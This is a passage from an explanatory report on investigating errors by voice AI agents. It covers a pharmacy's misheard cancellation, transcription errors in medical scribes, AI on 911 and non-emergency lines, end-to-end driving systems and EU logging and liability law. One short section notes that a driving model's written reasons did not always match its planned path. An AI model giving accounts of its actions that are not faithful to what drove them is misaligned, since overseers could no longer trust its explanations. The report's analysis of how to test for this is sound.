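Artificial Analysis also tested GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Sol as its backend, at lower reasoning effort, and the combination scored 59.3%. Both tests used the same voice model, so much of an agent's success probably depends on the backend, though this too was a single trial.

### Asking people whether the model misheard them

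Unlike any judge or investigator, real callers know what they meant to say. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses this knowledge on ChatLab, the data company Scale AI's chat platform. During ordinary conversations, users occasionally hear spoken replies from two unnamed models and choose the better one. They then mark whether the other model misheard them, gave an insufficient answer or sounded worse, and can mark more than one fault.

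Audio understanding was the characteristic weakness of GPT Realtime 1.5, at 51%. Users give reasons only for replies that lost, so this figure is not an error rate. They also have to infer a mishearing from the reply, which is weak evidence of what the model heard.

The results don't transfer easily to the pharmacy. Chitchat and open questions made up about three-quarters of the prompts, and Scale left out recordings shorter than five seconds, which would have excluded the patient's three-second sentence. For calls with a definite task, checking actions is more informative. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview* describes a check that requires every necessary final tool call to have the right arguments and allows no unintended final actions.

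The pharmacy could still ask callers whether the agent had misheard them. A "yes" wouldn't prove that it had, but it would be a good reason to save the recording and the trace before the usual deletion date.

### Why a replay is not the original call

If the pharmacy saved the patient's audio, it can replay the recording to the agent. Parloa found that results can differ from run to run, so the pharmacy needs many replays. Even then, it would be testing a system that differs from the original in several ways.

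A replay six months after the original session may test a different agent under the same product name, because the models may have changed. When GPT-Live launched in ChatGPT, OpenAI said it would keep updating the backend as it released new frontier models. Businesses that use the developer interface choose their own backend, but vendors retire models there too.

The replay's context may also be incomplete. OpenAI's harness can give the agent earlier turns of a conversation as text, but OpenAI notes that this doesn't restore pending work or hidden session state. If the patient had been talking for two minutes before the request, the original model had that audio in its context, while the replayed model has only a transcript, which may be wrong.

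Timing is harder to reproduce, because a recorded patient can't react. Suppose the agent in the original call waited until the patient had finished saying "Cancel the fifteen milligram, not the fifty." In the replay, it starts talking after "milligram", and "not the fifty" becomes an interruption. The same audio has now produced a different conversation, and later sentences on the recording may answer questions the agent hasn't asked. OpenAI therefore uses saved recordings for single requests and simulated callers for longer conversations.

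A test may also run at a different speed from a real call. τ-voice exchanges sound in slices of 200 milliseconds and can pause between them while the simulated caller decides what to say. Sierra says the pauses don't change what the agent hears, because the interfaces it tested measure time by the audio they receive. But OpenAI says testers can't pause this way with GPT-Live, which expects a continuous stream.

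The pharmacy can reproduce ordinary code much more exactly. It can rerun its cancellation function with the logged arguments on a copy of the database and see which order disappears. Replaying the audio through the models can only provide an estimate of how often the tested system makes this mistake with that audio, not recover what happened in the original call.

### Diagnosing the pharmacy call

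Suppose the pharmacy has the audio as the model received it, the tool calls, the state of its database and any text sent to a backend. As before, order 4417 is the fifty and order 4418 is the fifteen. The table shows what would support or weaken each explanation.

| Explanation | Supporting evidence | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The patient said "fifty" first | The recording has the doses in that order | The recording has "Cancel the fifteen" |
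| The voice model misheard the dose | The agent says "fifty" before acting; replays improve with a clearer recording | The agent says "fifteen" first, or the voice model's own tool call has a dose of 15 |
| The model heard the dose but chose the wrong order | The tool call has a dose of 15 with order 4417 | The agent repeats the wrong dose before it sees the orders |
| The backend made the error | Its request has "fifteen", but it asks to cancel 4417 | Its request already has the wrong dose |
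| The log was faulty and the backend acted on it | The backend's request contains the wrong transcript line | The request has the right dose, or there was no backend |
| The pharmacy's software made the error | The tool call names 4418, or the software ran an outdated call | A valid tool call names 4417 |

An incorrect log line could have caused the order's cancellation only if a model acted on it. Otherwise, the pharmacy still has to explain the cancellation.

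Starting with the direct records is quickest. The tool call and the database show within minutes whether the pharmacy's own software was at fault. The recording then shows what the patient said. If there was a backend, its saved request shows whether the error happened before or after the text reached it.

Suppose GPT-Live-1 took the call. If the recording contains "Cancel the fifteen" but the request that the pharmacy's software built from the transcript contains "Cancel the fifty", the faulty transcript is enough to explain the cancellation. The pharmacy can fix the problem by having GPT-Live-1 confirm the dose before the backend acts.

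A speech-to-speech model that makes its own tool calls is harder to diagnose. Suppose the recording contains "Cancel the fifteen" and the tool call contains only order 4417. The model may have misheard the request, or it may have chosen that order based on the patient's history. To help distinguish the two, the pharmacy replays the request in four versions, pairing each of two recordings with each of two order histories. The numbers of wrong cancellations in the table are invented.

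| Wrong cancellations in 100 replays | Patient's recording | Clear recording of the same words |
|---|---|---|
| Actual order history | 46 | 44 |
| History that favors neither dose | 3 | 2 |

These results would suggest that the order history causes the error, because a neutral history almost removes it while a clearer recording barely helps. If only the top left figure were high, the model would be relying on the history when the sound is unclear. If both figures for the patient's recording were high and both for the clear recording were low, the sound would be the likely cause.

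The pharmacy would know what to change, but not whether the history led the model to hear "fifty" or to choose that order after hearing "fifteen".

### Confirming before an irreversible action

The pharmacy could have avoided most of this by checking the dose with the patient before cancelling anything. An instruction to check helps, but it isn't reliable. The retail rules in τ-voice require the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes", and logical errors in Ray and colleagues' analysis include failing to confirm. In their example call, a customer agrees to exchange a jigsaw puzzle, but the agent never makes the exchange.

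The pharmacy could enforce the check in software by splitting the cancellation into two functions. The first would look up the order and return a code, and the second would cancel the order only if given that code and the patient's approval. A model that confirms in its own words might say "fifteen" and still cancel the fifty milligram tablets, so the pharmacy's software would write the question from the order the first function looked up: "This will cancel your fifty milligram tablets, five zero. Is that right?" If the agent had selected the wrong order, the patient would hear the mistake.

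A spoken "yes" can be ambiguous, though. In the realistic τ-voice calls, the agent was supposed to carry on when a caller murmured "mm-hmm" or spoke to someone else. OpenAI's model did so after only 2% of the murmurs and 10% of the remarks to others. An agent that reacts to these sounds could mistake one for consent. The pharmacy could ask the patient to name the dose again, which is harder to do by accident but also depends on speech recognition.

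Pressing a key on the phone is clearer, and the software can log it directly, but some callers can't easily do this, for instance while driving. A text message with the details would also be hard for some callers to use. Hutchison built Pepper's voice features for his father, who sometimes finds it hard to read a screen. Alternatively, the pharmacy could delay each cancellation by an hour so that the patient can undo it, but it would have to keep preparing an order that the patient may not want.

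Confirmation also takes time. If the question and answer add six seconds to each of 10,000 cancellations, callers spend nearly 17 more hours on the phone. OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for GPT-Live-1, so the extra time adds only $50 to the voice model bill, excluding the backend. The larger problem is probably that people who hear too many questions may lose patience and start answering "yes" without listening.

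It therefore makes sense to confirm only when a mistake would be costly. If $p$ is the chance of a wrong action, $r$ the share of errors that callers catch, $L$ the cost of an error and $c$ the cost of asking, confirmation pays when

$$p \, r \, L > c.$$

Suppose the agent picks the wrong order in 1% of cancellations, patients catch 80% of those errors when asked to confirm, and each uncaught error costs the pharmacy $60. Asking then saves an average of 48 cents per cancellation. The question takes six seconds of the caller's time, which costs 5 cents at $30 an hour, so the pharmacy should ask. If patients answered "yes" so automatically that they caught only 5% of the errors, asking would save 3 cents, which is less than it costs.

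The pharmacy can test the check before it goes live. In the run stage of OpenAI's harness, a developer can mark a step such as confirmation as critical. Any call that skips that step fails, even if the agent cancels the right order. The scenarios should include a patient who says "no" and one who answers too early, since an agent could pass every test with cooperative callers and still cancel an order after a refusal.

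## Consequences in clinics, emergency lines, call centres and vehicles

The pharmacy could investigate its mistake because it had kept the patient's audio and the tool calls. Clinics, emergency call centers, banks and carmakers keep different records. Several documented failures in these settings come from cascades or from systems whose design isn't public. These failures help show what evidence remains after an error, but not how often a speech-to-speech model would make one.

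### Clinics

A medical scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *For the record*, a review of these tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, describes a transcription step followed by one that turns the transcript into a record. Such a scribe is a cascade without the speech synthesis. The transcript should preserve what people said, but the note leaves much of it out, and deciding what can safely be omitted takes clinical judgment.

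The best-known evidence about the transcription step comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which tested OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper, on 13,140 short recordings in April and May 2023. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In 187 of the transcripts (1.4%), Whisper added phrases or whole sentences that nobody had spoken. The researchers classed 38% of these transcripts as harmful because the added text described violence, contained made-up facts about people or their health, or imitated an authority such as a newscaster.

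To find text that Whisper had invented, the researchers transcribed each recording twice and looked for passages that differed. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter." Whisper's first transcript added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and its second added text about sticks dipped in egg wash. This method would miss a sentence that Whisper invented identically both times, so the true rate may be higher. The method also doesn't count ordinary mishearings such as "fifty" for "fifteen".

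The 1.4% rate applies to recordings that averaged only ten seconds. A ten-minute consultation contains 60 stretches of that length, and if each had an independent 1.4% chance of containing invented text, 57% of consultations would contain some. That estimate is probably too high for ordinary patients, because speakers with aphasia supplied about 40% of the recordings and Whisper invented more text for people who paused a lot.

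Researchers have since tested Whisper on audio that contains no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of such inputs. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.88% for the same version on their own test set, so the rate seems to depend heavily on which sounds a tester picks. They cut their rate to 27.33% by adjusting Whisper's activations, though this slightly reduced accuracy on real speech. Outsiders can make this adjustment because Whisper's weights are public, but a hospital that rents a closed scribe can't.

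In an October 2024 Associated Press investigation, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, Burke and Schellmann reported that Nabla erased the original audio from its Whisper-based medical scribe for "data safety reasons". More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the tool, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million visits. Clinicians had to edit and approve each note, but nobody could later check the transcript against the consultation. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the journalists that errors can't be caught if the ground truth is taken away.

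Nabla had adapted Whisper to medical language, so the rate Koenecke and colleagues measured may not apply to its product. But without the audio, an outside auditor couldn't use past visits to measure the product's own rate.

Studies of AI scribes in use often depend on clinicians noticing the errors. In the outpatient trial *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of surveyed staff reported invented content, including medications, drug allergies and blood pressure readings that nobody had discussed. A fifth of those staff had seen it frequently. These are shares of staff, so they don't show how many notes contained invented content. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, providers in one medical group audited a random selection of their own notes. They considered the scribe safe as long as someone examined each note before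 submitting it. The researchers add that independent validation is difficult because the models are proprietary.

A clinician who reads the note right after the visit can check it against memory. If a patient disputes an allergy entry two years later, the clinician has probably forgotten what was said, and the note may be the only record left.

Researchers can locate errors more precisely when they keep the transcript or a recording. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care and found none that was consistently free of errors. Two got a better rating for the note than for the transcript, and one got the reverse. A good note is therefore weak evidence that the transcript was good, and errors can still enter the note when the transcript is good. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted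 Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* lists the relationship between recognition errors and note errors as a question for further research.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* includes the largest count of errors in generated notes, by Asgari and colleagues. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences and found invented content in 1.47% of them and an omission rate of 3.45%. They judged 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or management. Omissions may be harder for a busy reader to catch, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

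Some AI scribes now use a camera as well as a microphone. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested one on simulated medication histories and compared its output with a human's. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, or about 2%. It recorded a 145 mg product as 160 mg in one case, and a prawn allergy as no known allergies in another. The researchers could trace these errors because they had the video.

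Voice agents that talk to patients directly leave a bigger gap than scribes, because a scribe works alongside a clinician who heard the patient, while an agent's call may have no human witness apart from the patient. One of the early customers OpenAI quoted for GPT-Live-1 runs such agents. If an agent gives different advice because a caller sounds old, as models did in Tam and Chen's test of surgery recommendations, a transcript of the call would not show that the caller's voice affected the advice.

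### Emergency and non-emergency lines

The Seattle Fire Department uses AI from Corti, a Danish company, on all its 911 medical calls. Since December 2023, Corti's system has prompted dispatchers to send some callers to a nurse line in Texas instead of sending an ambulance right away. The public learned of this in June 2026 from Beekman's *Seattle uses AI to help triage divert 911 medical calls* (2026), a Seattle Times investigation. It isn't clear whether the system bases its prompts on a transcript or directly on the audio.

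Dispatchers make the final decision, so anyone investigating a disputed call would have to establish both why Corti's system produced a prompt and whether the dispatcher would have chosen the nurse line without it. The Next Web's *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (2026) reports that the department's medical director credited the AI with a 50% rise in nurse-line routing, which a spokesperson later corrected to 32%. Nobody has independently verified either number.

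The 32% rise in calls to the nurse line can't show how often dispatchers follow the prompts, though The Next Web infers from it that they do so more often than not. If the line went from 100 calls a week to 132, the extra 32 could have come from 40 prompts or from 400. Only a log of every prompt and the dispatcher's response would show the rate.

The department argues that Corti's system isn't a surveillance technology, partly because it doesn't store call audio. Not storing audio protects callers' privacy, but an investigator would need a recording from another source to find out what the system had received. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said that someone wrongly routed out of the 911 system "has a right to know how it happened".

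A wrong diversion can be dangerous with or without AI. In April 2022, Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911 about knee pain, reached the nurse line and waited more than ten hours for a callback. Weeks later she was dead in her home, and her estate is suing the city. She called more than a year before the live prompts began, so her case isn't evidence against them.

The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) is dated 31 August 2026, more than two and a half years after the prompts started, and describes the system as a pilot. It covers how the system collects, uses, shares and retains data. Ten days later, FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026) reported that the city was considering tracking ambulance wait times. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether callers who triggered a prompt waited longer than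 similar callers who didn't.

News emerged in November that a technology officer in the city government had warned the department in 2019 that AI could introduce bias based on accent, disability and race (FireRescue1, *Tech officer*, 2026). She had recommended that the department plan to share details with the public, but The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that little apparently came of her recommendations. Experts now want the city to suspend the system until it completes a public evaluation. The city could test for accent bias by playing the same emergency to the system in different accents and comparing the number of prompts.

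New Orleans lets AI answer some 911 calls but gives it only a very narrow decision to make. The city's communications district says the AI answers only when all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 meters of a reported incident, according to The Blaze's *New Orleans 911 shoots down report that it is replacing humans* (2026). The AI asks whether the caller is reporting that incident. Any answer except "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human. Callers who say yes are told that the incident is already known and that they should stay on the line if they are involved or have more information.

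The district still records the audio and data. An investigator could answer most questions from that record, because the AI's choice depends on one word. If a caller was reporting a second crash 150 meters from the first and said "yes" by mistake, the recording would show it.

A district spokesperson said that staff had audited every call in the trial and that "100 percent were processed properly". IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls* notes that the district didn't specify what this meant. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of calls. If an audit finds no errors in $n$ calls, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence, which is 1% for 300 calls and 0.1% for 3,000.

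AI is more common on non-emergency lines, where some centers let it handle whole conversations. The startup Aurelian sells an agent called Ava to more than 60 agencies. Ava took over 35,000 calls in six months in Lake County, Indiana, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*. It has taken over 200,000 since late 2024 in Snohomish County, Washington, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*.

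KIRO 7's *A bot named Ava is answering your non-emergency calls in Kitsap County* (2026) describes the record from a demonstration in which a caller reports following a drunk driver, the system labels the conversation a potential emergency, and Ava offers to transfer the caller to a dispatcher. The label shows what the system decided. It isn't clear whether Ava is a cascade or a single model, and a transcript on a dispatcher's screen could look the same either way.

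Lake County has a staff member check Ava's work, and in Snohomish County, Ava tells callers that a dispatcher will review the call. A reviewer working from a transcript could catch an emergency that Ava transcribed correctly and misjudged, but might miss one that Ava transcribed wrongly. To find such errors, the reviewer would need to listen to a sample of the calls that Ava didn't flag.

The agencies' published results mostly measure workload. Figueroa (2026), in *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*, reports that the San Diego County Sheriff's Office diverted almost 20% of non-emergency calls from its dispatchers in the first week of a similar system. Callers who still needed a dispatcher waited an average of 128 seconds on one Tuesday, down from 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier. WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of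 non-emergency calls* reports that AI handles more than 40% of non-emergency calls in Norfolk, Virginia, but that the manager gave no data showing faster emergency responses. Diversion rates don't measure accuracy, because an emergency that the AI wrongly kept from a dispatcher would count as a successful diversion.

Norfolk still has people answer its 911 line and gives them a live transcript from another product, according to WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026). A call taker who hears "fifteen" but reads "fifty" can ask the caller to repeat the number.

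### Banks, insurers and customer service

If a bank let a voice agent move money, the tool call for a transfer would have to contain the amount and payee the system acted on, whereas the pharmacy's cancellation call may contain only an order number. If a customer said "Send Anna fifteen dollars" and the tool call contained 50, the investigator could rule out a mix-up between two existing orders, but not the possibility that the system guessed the amount from what the customer usually sends Anna.

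Payees are probably a bigger risk than amounts. In the failed τ-voice calls that Ray and colleagues examined, names and email addresses caused the most trouble. A bank can limit the damage by letting the agent choose only from the customer's saved payees, but it would face the pharmacy's problem again if two of them were called Anna.

The customer has less evidence than the bank. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information about bereavement fares that a chatbot on its website had given Jake Moffatt, who had kept a screenshot. The case shows how much a written conversation helps the customer, but it involved typed advice, so it doesn't settle how a tribunal would treat an action taken on a misheard instruction. A caller usually leaves with a memory of the call and perhaps a bank statement, while the company holds any recording, the tool call and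 the agent's instructions.

Insurers face a problem similar to the clinics'. A caller may spend several minutes describing a claim, which software may then reduce to a short note. An engineer at Hugging Face told Burke and Schellmann that developers had built Whisper into "everything from call centers to voice assistants". OpenAI had recommended against using it for decisions where inaccuracy could lead to seriously flawed outcomes. If the note includes an invented sentence about who caused an accident, it could influence the claim long after the call, and the caller may never see it.

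### Vehicles

Self-driving software raises the same questions with images instead of sound. In a modular driving system, one component turns camera images, and sometimes radar or laser measurements, into a list of nearby objects. Another predicts how those objects will move, and a planner chooses a path. An engineer can check whether the list included a pedestrian when the planner chose the path.

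An end-to-end system uses one network to map images to a path, or directly to steering and braking. Tesla moved towards this design in early 2024, when by its own account it replaced more than 300,000 lines of city-driving code with a single network. Such a network may represent a pedestrian in its activations, but it doesn't have to produce an explicit record such as "pedestrian, 30 meters ahead".

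A car driven by an end-to-end model can still show other vehicles and pedestrians on its screen. If the display comes from an output that the steering doesn't use, it has the same weakness as a side transcript. It may show a pedestrian who had no effect on the steering, or omit one who did.

Recorded data became a central issue in a lawsuit over an older Tesla system. In 2019, a Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The car had sent Tesla data about the crash within minutes, but when the plaintiffs sought the data, Tesla said it didn't have it. An expert working for the plaintiffs later recovered the data from the car's computer.

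The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the car had detected the obstacle ahead but did not brake or warn the driver. Tesla denied hiding evidence and blamed the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and awarded about $243 million in damages against it.

That version of Autopilot used neural networks for perception and conventional code for planning, so it was closer to a cascade than to an end-to-end model. A record of detected objects was informative because the planning code used such detections. In a crash involving an end-to-end system, the same expert might recover the video and the steering commands but find no list of objects that the steering had depended on.

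Some newer driving models write out reasons for their actions. Alpamayo-R1, which Nvidia presented in 2025, produces a short explanation along with its planned path. Nvidia reported that further training improved the consistency between the two by 37% on the company's own measure, which implies that they hadn't always matched.

Even perfect consistency would not establish faithfulness. If the text reads "slowing for the pedestrian" and the car slows, it may still have slowed because of brake lights ahead. To check, a tester could edit the pedestrian out of the video and rerun the model. If the car slows just as much, the pedestrian wasn't necessary for the braking. The edit may introduce visual flaws that also affect the model, so the tester should make a similar edit to an unimportant part of the scene for comparison.

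### What an investigator would hold

The table compares the evidence each setting is likely to leave. The entries for the bank and the end-to-end car describe typical designs rather than a particular product.

| Setting | Record of what came in | Record of what the system did | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical scribe | Audio, if the vendor or clinic keeps it | The note, and perhaps the transcript | Clinic and vendor |
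| Seattle's 911 prompts | None stored by Corti's system; any other recording of the call | The dispatcher's choice, and the prompts if someone logs them | City and vendor |
| New Orleans' crash calls | Recorded audio | The outcome of one yes-or-no question | Communications district |
| Bank voice agent | Call recording, if the bank makes one | Tool call with amount and payee, and the account ledger | Bank |
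| End-to-end car | Camera video, if the car saves it | Speed, steering and braking | Manufacturer, and whoever has the car's computer |

A clinic with a two-step scribe could find out which step failed if it kept the audio and the transcript, so the evidence is missing mainly because of a decision about storage. Saving every frame from a car driven by an end-to-end network would show what reached the cameras, but an investigator would still need the network to test why the car steered as it did.

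Who holds the evidence matters as much as whether it was stored. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case could have an expert examine the car's computer because it had survived the crash. A patient who disputes an AI scribe's note has nothing comparable to examine once the vendor has erased the audio.

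## What the law requires to be recorded, disclosed and explained

Suppose the patient in the pharmacy case runs out of the fifty-milligram tablets and ends up in hospital. The patient then asks the pharmacy for the recording, an explanation and compensation. Each request falls under different laws, and some of the European rules that seem most relevant either don't apply yet or don't cover a pharmacy's order line.

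### Which voice systems count as high-risk

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reserves most of its duties for high-risk systems. It divides them between the provider, which develops a system and sells or uses it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. A system can be high-risk because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III or because it is part of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do.

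The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to the dates in the table.

| Voice system | Position under the AI Act | Main high-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks emergency calls or triages emergency patients | High-risk (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Assesses a person's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud | High-risk (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
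| Assesses risk or sets prices for life or health insurance | High-risk (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Recognizes emotions from a voice | High-risk (Annex III), and banned in some settings | 2 December 2027 |
| Works as part of a medical device that needs outside assessment | High-risk (regulated product) | 2 August 2028 |
| Takes instructions as part of a car's safety systems | Mostly left to vehicle safety law | Not directly applicable |
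| Handles pharmacy orders, bank transfers or general customer service | Usually not high-risk | None |

The Act is therefore unlikely to require logging for the pharmacy's agent. Its provider must still make sure callers know they are talking to an AI system, unless that is obvious. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists voice assistants among the systems covered by this duty, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give 2 August 2026 as its start date.

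According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), having a person make the final decision doesn't change whether a system is classified as high-risk, because human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose. A system like Seattle's, which gives dispatchers prompts they can ignore, would probably still be high-risk in the EU.

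The draft also treats several AI components as one system if together they materially influence a decision about someone. Suppose a bank's voice agent asks applicants for their income and passes the figure to a separate scoring model. If the agent hears "fifty thousand" as "fifteen thousand", the score changes, so the bank would have trouble arguing that the agent is only an interface. Procedural functions can still be exempt if they are genuinely separable and don't contribute to such a decision. The Commission published the draft for consultation in May 2026, and the final version may differ.

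If a type of system reaches the market before its date in the table, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank could therefore launch a voice-based credit system in November 2027 and run it unchanged without these duties. But providers retire voice models quickly, so the bank might soon have to replace the one it rents. That could well count as a significant change, especially if the new model made different mistakes.

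### Whether a side transcript is enough for the log

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring by the provider after sale, and monitoring by the deployer during use (European Commission, *Article 12*).

The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognize faces in a crowd. Their logs must include the input data that led to a match. *Record-keeping*, a guide from the appliedAI Institute, notes that the Act doesn't specify which data other systems must log, and that the choice depends on the system's purpose and risk assessment.

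Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other law, particularly data protection law, can change that period.

A speech-to-speech model that ranks emergency calls could give a call low priority when the caller says "He's not breathing" and the side transcript reads "He's now breathing." The log might contain only the transcript, the priority and the times. The Act doesn't explicitly settle whether this log is enough, so for now any answer is an interpretation. The Omnibus lists Articles 8 to 15 among the subjects for Commission guidelines, which may settle the question.

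The emergency service could argue that Article 12 requires a record of events and doesn't mention audio. Legislators required biometric identification systems to log input data, which suggests that they didn't mean to require it of every system. Storing text is also less intrusive than storing a voice recording.

But the log has to help identify situations in which the system creates a risk. In the example, the log shows a sensible response to a reassuring sentence, with no sign of the mishearing. Mishearing is one of the most obvious hazards for a system that ranks calls by voice, and a log that doesn't show it is of little use for monitoring. OpenAI's warning about its side transcripts supports this argument.

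The second argument seems stronger, at least for emergency calls. The log may not need its own copy of the audio, since it could refer to a recording the emergency service already keeps. It should also identify the model that wrote the transcript and the version of the model that ranked the call. Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", which is a weaker standard than proof of the model's internal state. In a credit application, a side transcript might be enough if the applicant also checked the recorded income on a screen, because the lender would then have an exact record of the figure it used.

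Article 12 concerns what a system is able to record, so a provider might comply by offering a recording option, even if the deployer leaves it switched off. The deployer would still have to monitor the system using whatever information remained. OpenAI's stored GPT-Live recordings are available for only 30 days, so a deployer that treats them as part of its log would have to copy them within that time to keep them for the required six months.

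### Instructions, oversight and the right to an explanation

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions that cover its accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Where relevant, the instructions must also explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. For a speech-to-speech model, this explanation should include a warning about any side transcript. The instructions should probably also report the model's accuracy on numbers and codes separately.

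Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to interpret and override its output, detect malfunctions and stop the system, while staying alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much. A dispatcher who sees only "He's now breathing" can't detect the mishearing, but would have a good chance of doing so if they could also hear the caller.

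Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when it makes a decision based on an AI system's output. The right covers most systems listed in Annex III. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

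This doesn't require a complete account of the model's computation. A lender could explain that its agent recorded an income of fifteen thousand and that the scoring model rejected the application because of that income. An applicant who earns fifty thousand would see the mistake at once, even without knowing why the agent made it.

The date Article 86 takes effect is open to dispute. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in another chapter, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that until then no system counts as high-risk, so it has no decision to explain. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation.

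### When responding to tone counts as emotion recognition

Under the Act, an emotion recognition system is one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which can include characteristics of a voice. This definition doesn't cover software that infers anger only from the words of a transcript. The Act's introductory notes also exclude software that detects a raised voice or a whisper, unless it uses that to infer an emotion.

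A speech-to-speech model is harder to classify because it may speak more gently to an anxious caller without ever producing the label "anxious". The definition depends on the system's purpose, so how the provider describes the system matters. If a vendor advertises that its agent detects frustration, or a business instructs the agent to transfer callers who sound upset, the system probably counts. If the caller's tone affects replies only as a by-product of training, it probably doesn't, though that is again an interpretation.

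Access to the model's activations wouldn't settle the question, because an internal representation of tone doesn't establish a purpose. Playing the system the same words in two tones of voice could at least show a regulator whether it responds to tone.

If a system does count, its deployer must tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. The Omnibus did not postpone this duty, which is discussed in William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(3) And 50(4) Transparency Obligations* (2026). The high-risk duties apply from December 2027.

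The Act also bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A call center can therefore use such a system on customers if it tells them, but it can't use one to check whether its staff sound angry. Both voices are on the same call, so the call center would have to exclude the employee's voice from the analysis.

### Compensation for a misheard instruction

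The revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) could help the patient claim compensation. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't at fault. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that the directive extends to AI and other software.

Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a correction moved the Directive's starting point by a day, so it now covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. An agent that entered service in October 2026 stays under the older rules unless someone later modifies it substantially.

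The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss. The hospitalized patient could claim under it, but a customer whose bank sent Anna 50 dollars instead of 15 would need another legal basis.

The patient's claim could proceed as follows:

1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the hospital record and the cancelled order.
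2. The court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. That could include the recording, the tool call and any request to a backend. The court can also require the defendant to present this evidence in an understandable form.
3. The patient has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. But the court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
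4. If technical or scientific complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the patient has shown that what it presumes is likely.
5. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

The Directive's introductory notes cite the need to explain an AI system's inner workings as an example of such a difficulty. The fourth step therefore fits the pharmacy case well. The patient could show that the agent had probably caused the wrong cancellation without having to show whether it had misheard or reasoned wrongly.

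A single mishearing may still not be a defect, because all speech systems make mistakes and the legal standard is the safety that people are entitled to expect. The patient's better argument would be that an agent is unsafe if it cancels medicine without first confirming the dose. That argument applies whether the model misheard "fifteen" or heard it correctly and chose the wrong order. But if the pharmacy claims that the patient first said "fifty", the dispute depends on the recording.

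The presumption for withheld evidence may not help the claimant if the recording no longer exists. The duty to disclose covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so routinely deleting a recording before anyone complained is different from refusing to disclose one. National rules on lost evidence could still count against the pharmacy, particularly if it deleted the recording after the complaint.

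Activations raise a similar problem, because the vendor probably didn't save them during the call. Reed Smith says companies may have to compile or classify existing evidence to make it understandable. It is less clear whether a court could order a vendor to replay the call and record new activations.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. By Reed Smith's count, with less than four months left, the position was:

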